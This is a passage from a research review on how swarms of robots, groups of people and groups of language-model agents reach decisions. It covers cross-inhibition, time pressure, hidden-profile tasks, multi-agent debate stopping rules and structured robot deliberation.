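When the choice is easy, interference makes the group much more accurate and only slightly less cohesive. In a harder choice, with Q = 0.9, the group avoids the wrong option but falls short of the 75% majority that Zakir and colleagues required, so a designer would have to accept a lower threshold. Adding more interference only weakens the majority further.

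The benefit also depends on which option the interference favours. If the options are nearly equal and most asocial updates favour the worse one, the same process breaks up a correct consensus instead. Random faults may therefore help a swarm, but an attacker who chooses which messages to alter will not.

Earlier experiments had similar results. Zakir, Dorigo and Reina (2024) studied communication errors in swarms of 100 simulated robots and 50 Kilobots that used cross-inhibition. A certain level of miscommunication made their decisions more accurate, because it let a swarm correct a mistake that cross-inhibition would otherwise have preserved. Reina and colleagues found that stubborn robots could also have this effect if equal numbers supported each option.

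Ohlinger and Sasaki (2026) argue in *How miscommunication can improve collective performance in social insects* that errors in tandem running can help an ant colony forage under some environmental conditions. Foraging differs from agreeing on one nest because a colony can use several food sources at once. Their work therefore supports the idea that communication errors can be useful, but not the explanation that they remove a wrong consensus.

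Errors in counting neighbours' opinions can also help a better option spread from a minority, but those errors involve opinions that members actually hold. An altered message or a stubborn robot can keep an opinion in circulation even when no ordinary member holds it.

### Choices among three or five options

*Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2016) extends the stop-signal equations to any number of nest sites. Scouts for each site inhibit scouts for every other site, and do so more often if their own site is better. Zakir and colleagues used a similar extension to compare the robot rules with two, three and five options.

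Agreement became harder as options were added. In the hardest case, all the inferior options were equally good (Q = 0.92) and asocial updates were spread evenly over the options. The voter rule lost much of its majority even when less than 10% of updates were asocial. Cross-inhibition kept about the same level of agreement until roughly 15% of updates were asocial, but it reached deadlock sooner with more options.

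This is because four fifths of evenly spread asocial updates go against the leading option when there are five options, compared with half when there are two, and because the leader's supporters also meet supporters of four rival options. Solving the equations for equally good options gives the following limits for cross-inhibition.

| Number of options | A tie breaks by itself if the asocial share is below | No option can keep a lead if the share is above |
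|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 23% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 22% |

Between the two limits, the outcome depends on how opinions are divided at the start. With five options and 15% asocial updating, a group that starts with a clear favourite can keep it, but an evenly divided group stays divided.

Zakir and colleagues found one exception to the general pattern, in which the voter rule sometimes produced slightly more agreement with three options than with two when the third option was very poor. Supporters of the poor option seldom broadcast, so they behaved much like undecided robots, which in effect gave the voter rule a weak form of the undecided state.

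### Mixing simple robots with more careful ones

Cross-inhibition is one defence against stubborn robots, and having robots consult more neighbours is another. Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*, asked whether every robot needs to consult more neighbours, given that reading messages takes effort. They used equations to model swarms in which some robots copied one neighbour and the rest followed the majority of eight messages.

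The swarms faced two kinds of attack by stubborn robots, which always broadcast at the maximum rate, whatever the quality of their option. In the first, all the stubborn robots supported the worse option. In the second, some supported the better option and others the worse, which tended to keep the swarm undecided. The group supporting the better option was equal in number to 5% of the cooperative robots, while the size of the rival group varied.

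Antonic and colleagues scored each outcome by its regret, the quality the swarm missed out on. If the better option has quality 1 and the other has quality Q, regret is 0 for choosing the better option, 1 − Q for choosing the other and 1 for failing to decide. They measured how much communication a decision took by the average number of messages a robot read before 70% of the swarm agreed.

Swarms of only majority-rule robots had the lowest regret, but up to a fifth of the robots could use the voter rule instead without making the average result worse. In the attack designed to cause indecision, the limit was 15%. When 20% of the robots use the voter rule, robots read an average of 6.6 messages each per step, compared with 8 when they all use the majority rule.

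In a swarm of voter-rule robots, adding the first few majority-rule robots brought the largest improvement. Until majority-rule robots made up about half the swarm, each extra message read reduced regret two to four times as much as it did in the next stage. If avoiding mistakes mattered much less than reading few messages, a swarm of only voter-rule robots was best.

In the same study, cross-inhibition, where robots become undecided before switching, gave better results than switching directly when robots read one message at a time. When they followed the majority of eight messages, switching directly gave lower regret at a lower cost. Checking eight messages already gives a robot some protection against a misleading one, so an extra pause may add little except delay. Cross-inhibition is therefore most useful for robots that can't read many messages at each update.

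These results come only from equations for very large swarms that start almost evenly split. The scoring also favours decisive swarms, because with Q = 0.9, failing to decide counts as ten times worse than choosing the wrong option. This weighting suits a swarm that must act, but not one that can safely wait or ask for help.

Zakir and colleagues describe a use for indecision in swarms that report to a human operator. When a voter swarm has only a slim majority, the operator can infer that the options are close or that something is interfering with the decision. A cross-inhibition swarm reaches a large majority in either case, even if it picked the option by chance.

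### When a fast wrong choice is good enough

How much cross-inhibition's mistakes matter depends partly on how much worse the wrong option is. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, argue that animals usually receive the value of whatever they choose, even if it isn't the best available, and so should balance speed against value instead of accuracy.

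Suppose a swarm must choose between nests of quality 1 and 0.9. Tossing a coin gives an average quality of 0.95, so even perfect deliberation can add only 0.05. If each hour of waiting is as bad for the swarm as losing 0.1 in nest quality, it should deliberate for less than half an hour. With qualities of 1 and 0.5, perfect deliberation adds 0.25 and could justify up to two and a half hours of waiting.

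Cross-inhibition fits this argument fairly well, because it settles quickly on one of two similar options and makes fewer mistakes as the difference in quality grows. March-Pons and colleagues defend their faster but less accurate version of the stop signal on the same grounds.

A swarm also needs to consider whether both options are bad. The drift-diffusion model responds only to the difference between two options, so it treats two excellent nests and two terrible ones alike. The honeybee model in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* does not. Let v be the value of two equally good sites on the model's scale. Scouts discover sites and recruit to them at rates proportional to v, and they abandon them at a rate of 1/v. The swarm breaks the tie only if its stop signals are stronger than

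4v³ / (v² − 1)².

The required stop-signal strength is about 3.6 for sites with v = 2, but only 1.7 for sites with v = 3. A swarm with a stop-signal strength of 2 would choose quickly between two sites with v = 3 but remain divided between two with v = 2. About 19% of the divided swarm's scouts would still be uncommitted and free to look elsewhere. If they found a much better third site, the swarm could choose it. If they found nothing, the swarm could gradually strengthen its stop signals until it accepted one of the poor sites, since a poor home is better than none.

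The deadlock is useful here because the swarm is still searching, but it is much less useful to robots that already know all the options. The experiments by Seeley et al. also do not show that real swarms wait longer when the sites are poor, because each swarm had only one pair of identical boxes.

Pirrone and colleagues make an exception for decisions about danger, where missing a predator is far worse than fleeing unnecessarily, as with the meerkats' alarms. Cross-inhibition doesn't guard against the worse mistake, because it favours whichever option gains more support. A designer would have to account for the harm of a missed danger when setting how often robots advertise each option.

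## What does time pressure do to groups of people?

Time pressure tends to make groups of people less accurate when they have to combine facts that only some of them know. In one experiment, three-person groups with a reason to hurry took under four minutes on average and chose correctly 27% of the time. Groups with no reason to hurry took about twelve minutes and chose correctly 45% of the time.

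Most of the robots in the earlier experiments could broadcast only an opinion. People can also explain their opinions, so one person with a decisive fact can change the majority's mind. But explaining takes time, and whoever speaks first can influence everyone who speaks later.

### When the first answer helps and when it misleads

In the drift-diffusion model, a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. In 2020, Alan Tump, Timothy Pleskac and Ralf Kurvers extended the model to people who choose when to answer and can see the answers others have already given. Tump, Deffner and colleagues (2023), in *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*, explain how the two kinds of information combine. Each answer changes the drift of everyone who is still deciding:

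drift = A + s(m₁ − m₂)

Here A is the drift from the person's own evidence, m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of people who have already chosen the better and the worse option, and s is how strongly the person follows others.

A follower with a drift of 0.1 and thresholds at ±10 chooses wrongly 11.9% of the time when deciding alone. In this example, s is 0.15 and the follower's evidence is evenly balanced when someone else answers. A correct answer raises the follower's drift to 0.25 and cuts the error rate to 0.7%. A wrong answer lowers the drift to −0.05 and raises the error rate to 73%. The next table shows the follower's overall error rate when each of three kinds of people answers first.

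| First person to answer | Average time to answer | First person's errors | Follower's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drift and thresholds as the follower | 76 | 11.9% | 9.3% |
| Expert (drift of 0.2) | 48 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Hasty person (thresholds at ±5) | 23 | 26.9% | 20% |

Experts and hasty people both answer early, so early answers help a group if its fastest members are its most skilled but mislead it if those members are just impatient.

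Followers can protect themselves by ignoring small majorities and copying only large ones, much as ants wait for a quorum. The first few answers then stay nearly independent, so individual errors can cancel out. According to Tump and colleagues, groups whose members readily copy small majorities decide faster but less accurately.

In Caginalp and Doiron's model, another person's answer is a single push, whereas in this one it is a lasting change in drift. *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments* found both effects in one experiment. Participants answered about 3.1 seconds after seeing someone else's judgment, and by then the push had moved their evidence roughly four times as far as the drift had. The drift has longer to build up when the other judgment arrives early, which helps explain why early speakers have more influence.

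### Pairs with one hasty member

Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025), in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, studied how pairs make decisions when one partner is hastier than the other. Their 84 participants saw 40 red and blue dots for a third of a second and had up to ten seconds to decide which colour was more common. A correct answer earned 100 points minus two for every second taken, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

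Working alone, participants took 2.3 seconds on average and were right 67% of the time. Slower participants tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. The participants then did the same task in 42 pairs, and each could see their partner's answer as soon as the partner gave it. They didn't have to agree, and each earned points only for their own answers.

The partner who needed less evidence usually answered first. The less evidence this hastier partner needed, the less accurate the pair was, while the amount the more careful partner needed made no clear difference. Yet participants were no less accurate in pairs than they had been alone. The hastier partners became more cautious in pairs, and when they saw the other person's answer first, they gave it more weight than the careful partners did.

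Working in pairs could improve accuracy only slightly in this task. In simulations based on the participants' behaviour, even the best use of a partner's answers raised a person's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Both partners saw the same dots, so neither had information the other lacked.

### How a wrong answer spreads

An information cascade occurs when people have good reason to follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* describes a classic test by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. Urn A holds two white balls and one black, and urn B holds two black and one white. Participants take turns looking at one ball drawn from the chosen urn, putting it back and announcing which urn they think was picked.

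Suppose the first two people both say A. The third person can infer that both saw white balls, which makes A four times as likely as B. If the third person sees a black ball, the odds fall only to two to one, so A is still the better guess. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their guesses add no new information.

Suppose people go with their own ball whenever the earlier guesses favour the other colour by only one. The first two people then start a wrong cascade one time in nine and a correct one four times in nine. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the next two people start afresh. In the long run, one cascade in five is wrong, however many people take part. If 25 people instead showed each other the balls they had drawn, the majority colour would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

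The experimenter decides who speaks when in this test, so the first speaker has no better evidence than anyone else. When people can choose when to answer, those with strong evidence may answer first. In *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders*, Reina, Bose and colleagues (2023) modelled groups of people who share how confident they are. Groups whose members all decided at the same time were prone to information cascades, but when members decided at different times, the early decisions tended to be correct and steered the rest of the group away from errors.

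The time a person takes to decide can give others useful information. In a cascade experiment in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*, participants who could see how long others had taken were more likely to break away from a wrong cascade. A long pause before following the crowd may reveal that a person's own evidence pointed the other way. A tight deadline could remove this information, because people with weak evidence would have to answer as quickly as everyone else.

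Groups can also collect independent votes before anyone sees the others' choices. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing other people's votes improves a group's choice if members first voted independently, but makes it worse if they didn't.

Deng (2025) studied six groups of 15 people and found that the timing of a critical piece of information affected how opinions developed but not the final opinions. Six groups are too few to rule out a modest effect on the final opinions.

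### Facts that only one person knows

Counting votes can't help a group if nearly everyone's partial information favours the wrong option. Psychologists create this situation with a "hidden profile" task. They give every member the facts that favour a worse option, but split the facts that favour the best one across the group. Members can find the best option only by pooling what they know.

Groups often fail to pool what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that discussion is biased towards facts that members already have in common. This is partly because more people can mention a shared fact. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. If a shorter discussion reduces each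 person's chance to 10%, these figures fall to 27% and 10%. Haste therefore reduces the number of facts mentioned and makes shared facts a larger part of the discussion.

Groups can make worse decisions when members begin by stating their preferences. In experiments by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, reported by the British Psychological Society, groups that began this way paid less attention to the relevant information and chose worse candidates. Independent votes are useful when each reflects separate evidence, as in the urn test, but in a hidden profile they mostly reflect the same misleading facts.

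### What happens when groups hurry

Janice Kelly and Steven Karau (1999) gave three-person groups a choice between two cholesterol drugs. They told some groups to decide as quickly as possible and others to take as long as they needed. Time pressure made decisions worse when members began with a mild preference for the wrong drug. When members began with a strong preference for the wrong drug, hurried groups seemed to do slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

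Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, suspected that the set-up had produced this odd result. None of Kelly and Karau's groups had felt much pressure. The hurried ones had also imagined reporting to the company president, which may have made them more careful. Bowman therefore ran a similar experiment with 118 three-person groups of students and a stronger incentive to hurry. Some groups could win $60 by choosing the right drug. Others were given a stopwatch and could win the money only if they were also among the fastest to choose correctly.

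The full set of facts listed 12 benefits and 9 problems for drug B, and the reverse for drug A. But each member's sheet showed only 4 benefits and 7 problems for B, and the reverse for A. Before discussion, just 13% of members preferred B, the better drug. If their preferences were independent, an immediate majority vote would have picked B only about 5% of the time.

Bowman also varied whether members could consult their sheets during the discussion, and whether the sheets underlined the facts that nobody else had.

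| Information available during discussion | Hurried groups that chose B | Unhurried groups that chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 3 of 16 (19%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Fact sheets | 7 of 30 (23%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Fact sheets with private facts underlined | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

Hurried groups talked for 218 seconds on average and unhurried ones for 715. Because Bowman assigned the incentives, the gap in accuracy is good evidence that pressure caused errors. Members of hurried groups also reported focusing more on facts everyone knew, which fits this explanation, although Bowman did not check what they said.

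Time pressure seems to have made no difference when members relied on memory, perhaps because they had forgotten the facts they needed. But there were too few groups to establish that pressure mattered more when members had the sheets. Underlining the private facts on the sheets helped hurried groups almost as much as removing the time pressure did.

A doctoral dissertation that Kelly supervised, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, supports Bowman's result. Time pressure worsened decisions only when members began with a strong consensus on the wrong drug. In the 1999 experiment, there were signs that time pressure helped in this situation.

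Karau and Kelly's theory is that time pressure narrows a group's attention to the facts that seem most important. This helps the group if those facts are decisive and harms it if they are misleading. As Bowman points out, the theory doesn't predict which facts will attract attention.

*Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups and teams, concludes that time pressure generally impairs performance because it limits people's capacity to think, and argues that researchers should distinguish performance from productivity. In Bowman's experiment, hurried groups made about 4.4 correct decisions per hour of discussion, and unhurried groups made about 2.3. But hurried groups also made about 12 wrong decisions per hour, compared with fewer than three for unhurried groups. Hurrying would make sense only if mistakes did almost no harm and the groups always had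 another decision to make.

### Why longer discussions are not always better

Bowman found a correlation of 0.37 between discussion length and a correct choice. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between hurried and unhurried groups. Groups with fact sheets talked longer than groups that relied on memory, so part of the correlation may reflect better information rather than extra time.

Hard decisions take longer and produce more errors, so short discussions can look more accurate than long ones when researchers don't control for difficulty. Field studies of deadlines face a similar problem. Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015), in *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion*, studied perceived time pressure in 111 project teams, but a difficult project can both make a team feel rushed and lower the quality of its work.

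Some experiments have lengthened discussions without improving decisions. Bowman's review describes one in which groups that sat talked for longer than groups that stood, but made no better decisions. In another, groups told to value accuracy also talked for longer without deciding better. Mock juries in one study reached their decisions in much the same way under different time limits.

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority is another way to prolong a discussion. Suppose each of three people has an independent 70% chance of favouring the right option. A majority vote is correct 78% of the time. Under a unanimity rule, 34% of groups agree on the right option at once, 3% agree on the wrong one, and 63% have to keep talking. If the lone dissenter then gives in, the decision takes longer but accuracy is still 78%. The rule makes the group more accurate only if the discussion brings out something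 that helps dissenters who are right more than those who are wrong.

### Adding a language model to the discussion

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help people discuss a hidden profile. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job in a text chat. Each member saw four public ratings of every candidate and two private ones. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings overall, but each member's own information favoured a different candidate.

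A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that messaged the whole group, and in the remaining third each member had a private one. The facilitator, which ran on GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute or argue against an emerging consensus. It had neither the candidates' ratings nor the name of the best candidate.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) made the correct decision, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of facilitator. The odds of a correct decision were about 2.7 times as high with a facilitator, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 6.3.

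Longer discussion probably doesn't explain the improvement, because groups in all three conditions exchanged similar numbers of messages and replied at similar speeds. Córdova and colleagues give only an overall median discussion length, 7.7 minutes, so length could still have differed modestly between conditions.

Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more private information than groups without a facilitator. On average, they mentioned 2.3 of the six private ratings of the best candidate, compared with 1.7. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not significantly more than 1.7. But for the same amount of discussion, they repeated public information only about half as often as groups without a facilitator.

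The scoring rule may explain how private facilitators helped without bringing out many more facts. A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and each member earned a $1.50 bonus if they did. Both kinds of facilitator made unanimous votes more likely and increased messages of agreement by nearly 60%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from groups in which one or two members already favoured the best candidate and persuaded the rest.

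The votes are consistent with this. In some groups, only one member had seen enough by the end to identify the best candidate. Of these groups, 5 of 20 without a facilitator voted unanimously for that candidate, compared with 12 of 27 with private facilitators and 7 of 18 with a shared one. These samples are small, and Córdova and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. They also required every group to talk for at least five minutes, longer than Bowman's hurried groups took on average, so a facilitator might help less when a group has to decide sooner.

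## Do groups of language-model agents decide better with more rounds of discussion?

In most experiments, language-model agents decide better after reading one another's answers once, but later rounds add little and sometimes lower accuracy. More rounds do not help if no agent mentions the fact that should decide the question.

An agent here is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. In the usual procedure, which *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) sets out formally, every agent first answers the question independently. In each later round, it reads all the answers from the previous round and keeps or changes its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's decision. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although the agents don't have to take opposing sides.

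Discussion among language-model agents differs from estimating the quality of nest sites. Most tests use questions with one right answer, so there is no quality ratio, and accuracy is the share of questions the group gets right. The agents usually all read the same question and observe nothing new between rounds, so longer discussion doesn't add evidence as longer scouting does. Agents don't advertise right answers for longer than wrong ones, so a right answer spreads only if the reasoning behind it is more convincing. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes.

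### What takes the time

Researchers measure decision time in rounds, in seconds or in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The number of rounds can be misleading, because a round normally lasts until the slowest agent has finished. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, measured this with the models GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

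| Questions | Average rounds to agreement | Fastest agent, per round | Slowest agent, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 2.0 | 1.3 s | 15.2 s |
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 2.3 | 2.5 s | 45.0 s |
| AIME (competition maths) | 4.1 | 5.8 s | 370.6 s |

At these averages, a group that waits for everyone needs about 25 minutes for an AIME problem. Removing the slowest model wouldn't solve this, because different models were slowest in different rounds.

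### What later rounds add

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, varied the number of rounds for ten teams that each combined different small models. Accuracy was 84.6% before discussion and 87.2% after the agents read one another's answers once. It then stayed flat up to the fifth round, though on one set of common-sense questions it fell after the second round. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports its best results with four rounds. In later rounds, agents swapped answers or stayed deadlocked.

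Forcing agents to keep talking may even make their decisions worse. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) had agents discuss multi-step reasoning questions for a set number of rounds before they could vote. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of rounds rose, which Kaesberg attributes to agents drifting away from the question. The results were noisy, and the model, Llama 3 8B, is small and old by current standards.

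In Kaesberg's standard set-up, one agent drafted an answer and the others responded in turn, so an early mistake could influence all the agents. When every agent wrote its own first draft, average accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 58.3% to 62.8%.

Discussion can remove the accuracy gained by voting. If three agents each have an independent 70% chance of being right, an immediate majority vote is right 78% of the time, as in the earlier example with three people. If the agents instead copy one another at random until they all agree, as under the voter rule with two equally good options, the group is right only 70% of the time. For discussion to beat the immediate vote, when two agents disagree, the wrong one must switch to the other's answer more than about one and a half times as often as the right one does. If the wrong one switches twice as often, the group is right 83% of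 the time.

But the time spent on discussion could instead be used to collect more votes. Nine independent agents with the same 70% accuracy would reach a correct majority 90% of the time. To match that through discussion, three agents would have to switch to right answers nearly four times as often as to wrong ones.

### Independent votes at the same cost

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng compared discussion with independent answers in 23 small open models. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine answers. They also collected nine independent answers from the same model and took the most common one. They chose small models because the strongest ones already answer nearly all such questions correctly.

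| Questions | One agent | Three agents, three rounds | Nine independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion beat a single agent wherever there was much room to improve, but it didn't beat nine votes taken without discussion. It also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, because agents had to reread the growing conversation. Most of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore seems to come from collecting several answers.

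Nine votes also helped much less than they would have if errors were independent. They raised average accuracy on MMLU from 70% to only 77%, probably because a model that gets a question wrong once often gets it wrong again. Teams of different models that discussed the questions scored about one percentage point lower than nine separate votes from the same models.

An easily missed technical fault can distort the comparison between discussion and voting. Long discussions sometimes grew too large for a model to read in full. Before Ferreira and colleagues corrected this, discussion appeared 1.8 points worse than voting, and afterwards the two were level.

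Other comparisons gave less uniform results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion was slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), a more elaborate form of discussion beat nine independent votes on all three models tested. That system also used a memory of past experience and confidence estimates, which plain voting lacks, so its advantage may not be due to discussion alone.

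*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates the effect of reading others' answers from that of having time to reconsider, by comparing agents that revised their answers after reading their teammates' with agents that revised alone. With one model, Ministral, the agents working alone were right and the discussing team was wrong on 33.3% of a set of hard maths problems, and the reverse happened on 5.7%. In more than half of the cases where only the agents working alone were right, most of the discussing agents had been right in the first round. The other two models showed a much smaller difference in the same direction.

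### Rules for stopping early

If most of the benefit comes early, a group can save time by stopping once its answer looks stable. Ruan, Wang and colleagues built a system called Aegean that accepts an answer when at least α agents have given it in β consecutive rounds. (This α is unrelated to the pooling error.) As soon as enough answers match, the system cancels the agents still working.

Suppose three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and the correct answer is 13. With α = 2 and β = 1, the group accepts 17 at once. With β = 2, it waits for another round. If one agent notices its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13, the count starts again, and the group accepts 13 if two agents still support it in the third round.

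With commercial models, this rule cut the average time from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on GSM8K and from 72.5 to 26.4 seconds on AIME, compared with waiting for every agent. Agents wrote over 75% fewer tokens on GSM8K, but only about 10% fewer on Mathematical Olympiad problems, where they agreed late. Accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

A group of agents can stop discussing too early. In tests on GSM8K, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, while waiting for the majority to last two rounds gave about 98%. Waiting for three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy.

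The number of agents that must agree, α, works much like a quorum threshold. When five models worked on Olympiad problems, accepting the first answer took 17 seconds but was almost always wrong. Requiring three to agree raised accuracy to about 43% and the time to 1,346 seconds. Requiring all five took 1,695 seconds and was no more accurate.

Ruan and colleagues prove that the system's successive answers never get worse if an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test shows that this assumption isn't always true. After a small Llama model read DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems, its accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, but 70% of the solutions it read were right. Some agents in *The Cost of Consensus* violated the assumption more seriously by giving up correct answers.

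*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) bases a stopping rule on the sequential probability ratio test. After each round, another model scores how closely the agents agree, from 0 to 1, and the test uses these scores as its observations. The discussion stops when the test's running total reaches either the threshold for useful convergence or the threshold for a lack of it. Morandi set both thresholds for 5% error rates.

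The rule worked well on GSM8K. Three strong models stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds and answered 97.0% of questions correctly. With five fixed rounds, they answered 99.0% correctly but needed about four times as many model calls. The test had around 200 questions, so the difference in accuracy is about four answers.

On MMLU, the same rule used all eight rounds allowed on 99.5% of questions. It took about twice as much computation as five fixed rounds and was about as accurate. The agents agreed just as closely when they were wrong as when they were right, so the running total did not tend to move towards either threshold. A sequential test saves time only if its observations carry information about the right answer, and agreement between agents may not carry any.

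A good decision also depends on how the group picks its final answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model trained to decide when to stop a discussion and to choose the answer. With small Llama agents, it scored 67.2% on MMLU when it did both, 63.6% when it only chose the answer after three fixed rounds, and 62.4% when it only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer.

A system can also decline to answer. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes cautiously estimating a discussion's reliability by comparing it with similar earlier discussions whose results are known. If the estimate is high enough, the system answers. Otherwise it continues the discussion, and if the estimate is still too low after the last round, it refers the question to a person.

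### Do agents agree too early?

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined why 3,211 discussions of more than one round ended in wrong decisions. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. A language model summarised each discussion and tagged its errors, citing evidence from the text. The researchers then grouped the tags into types of failure, and human annotators checked a sample of 200 discussions.

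In 1,913 of the failed discussions, or about 60%, agents settled on an answer without independently checking it (premature consensus). In 790, or about 25%, answers changed from round to round without a clear reason in the evidence (answer drift). A discussion could have both problems.

These counts seem to suggest that agents often fail because they stop too early. Premature consensus was also more common in failed discussions (71%) than in successful ones (about 20%) on a comparable mix of questions. But the labelling may account for some of this difference, because the model that labelled the failures was told that the answers were wrong, while the one that labelled the successes was not told the outcome.

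A fairer comparison used 152 pairs of discussions. Both discussions in a pair addressed the same question, but one reached the right decision and the other the wrong one. The model that annotated them didn't see the outcomes. It identified premature consensus in 134 of the 304 discussions, split almost evenly between right and wrong decisions. Agents often agree without checking and turn out to be right, so premature consensus alone doesn't explain why a group fails.

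Groups of agents that agreed in the first round were right about 82% of the time, while those that went on longer were right 46% of the time. As with groups of people, harder questions may account for much of the difference, so discussion length is also a poor guide to whether more rounds help.

Whether discussion improved on the initial majority's choice depended on the subject. On MMLU questions, 13% of discussions turned a wrong majority into a right decision, and 1.4% turned a right majority into a wrong decision. On ethics questions, the figures were 3% and 12%.

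Larger groups did worse when only a minority of agents had the right answer at first. Groups of three ended up right in about 41% of these cases and groups of seven in about 12%, according to the counts that Pitre and colleagues report, perhaps partly because a lone correct agent faces more opponents in a larger group. Letting agents look up documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required facts from several documents.

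Pitre, Hou and colleagues found poor information sharing in only 29 of the failed discussions. But the agents mostly worked from the same question, so they had few private facts to share. Testing whether groups fail to share important facts requires tasks that divide the facts between agents.

### When each agent knows something different

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted the hidden-profile tasks used with people. Its test set, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks, according to *Consilience* (2026). A task is suitable if agents usually solve it when they have all the facts but usually get it wrong before discussion, when each has only its own share.

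*Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for simulated robots. The robots, controlled by models that can read both text and images, had to decide whether to go ahead with a task or stop because of a hidden danger. Each robot had its own camera view and often had information that the others lacked. Stopping was the right decision in half the cases, so a team that always stopped would score 50%.

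In 62% of the wrong decisions that researchers analysed from the kitchen cases, a robot had failed to share a necessary fact. In one case, three robots had to decide whether to serve Bob a sandwich. One knew that Bob reacted to cow's-milk cheese, another had a deep-yellow cheese on its plate, and the third knew that yellow cheese came from cow's milk. Each robot considered only the food on its own plate, saw no danger and voted to go ahead, and they spent the remaining rounds discussing how to assemble the sandwich.

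More rounds of discussion did little to help. Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues varied the number of rounds from 1 to 20 and found that accuracy changed over the first few, then levelled off. Teams of five or seven robots were not consistently better than teams of three, and with two of the three models tested, larger teams did worse. Weighting votes by confidence made almost no difference, and letting a randomly chosen robot decide had only small effects that varied by model.

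Giving every robot all the facts and images made a much larger difference. In a living-room task, accuracy rose from 60% to 88% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 55% to 100% with GPT-5.6 luna and from 65% to 98% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The models could usually solve the problem when they had all the information, so most of their errors came from failing to share or combine what they knew. The evidence for this explanation is much stronger than the evidence, from counts of premature consensus, that the groups erred by stopping too early.

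The researchers then designed a structured discussion called HUDDLE. The robots first ask about anything missing or unclear, then report their private facts and relevant observations, all without voting. Next, each robot uses the reported evidence to mark every condition for going ahead as satisfied, failed or unknown, and plans how to fill the gaps. The robots discuss the decision and vote only after these steps. An optional final step stops the task if a minority still insists that it is unsafe.

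HUDDLE also controls when robots act by making them announce a planned move and letting teammates review it first. In a bedroom task, robots had to find the right medicine and check whether someone had already given the dose. Each robot could inspect only one of two places, and the right choice depended on what a teammate found first. In all 60 runs with open discussion, one robot moved its camera in the first round, before it could receive that information. It inspected the wrong place half the time, and later discussion could not give it another look.

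The table compares the methods in the bedroom task. HUDDLE includes the optional final step.

| Method | Model calls | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion, 5 rounds | 18 | 50% | 58% |
| Open discussion, 10 rounds | 33 | 48% | 43% |
| Open discussion, 20 rounds | 63 | 50% | 58% |
| Open discussion, 17 rounds, with reviewed moves | 54 | 50% | 67% |
| HUDDLE | 54 | 70% | 85% |

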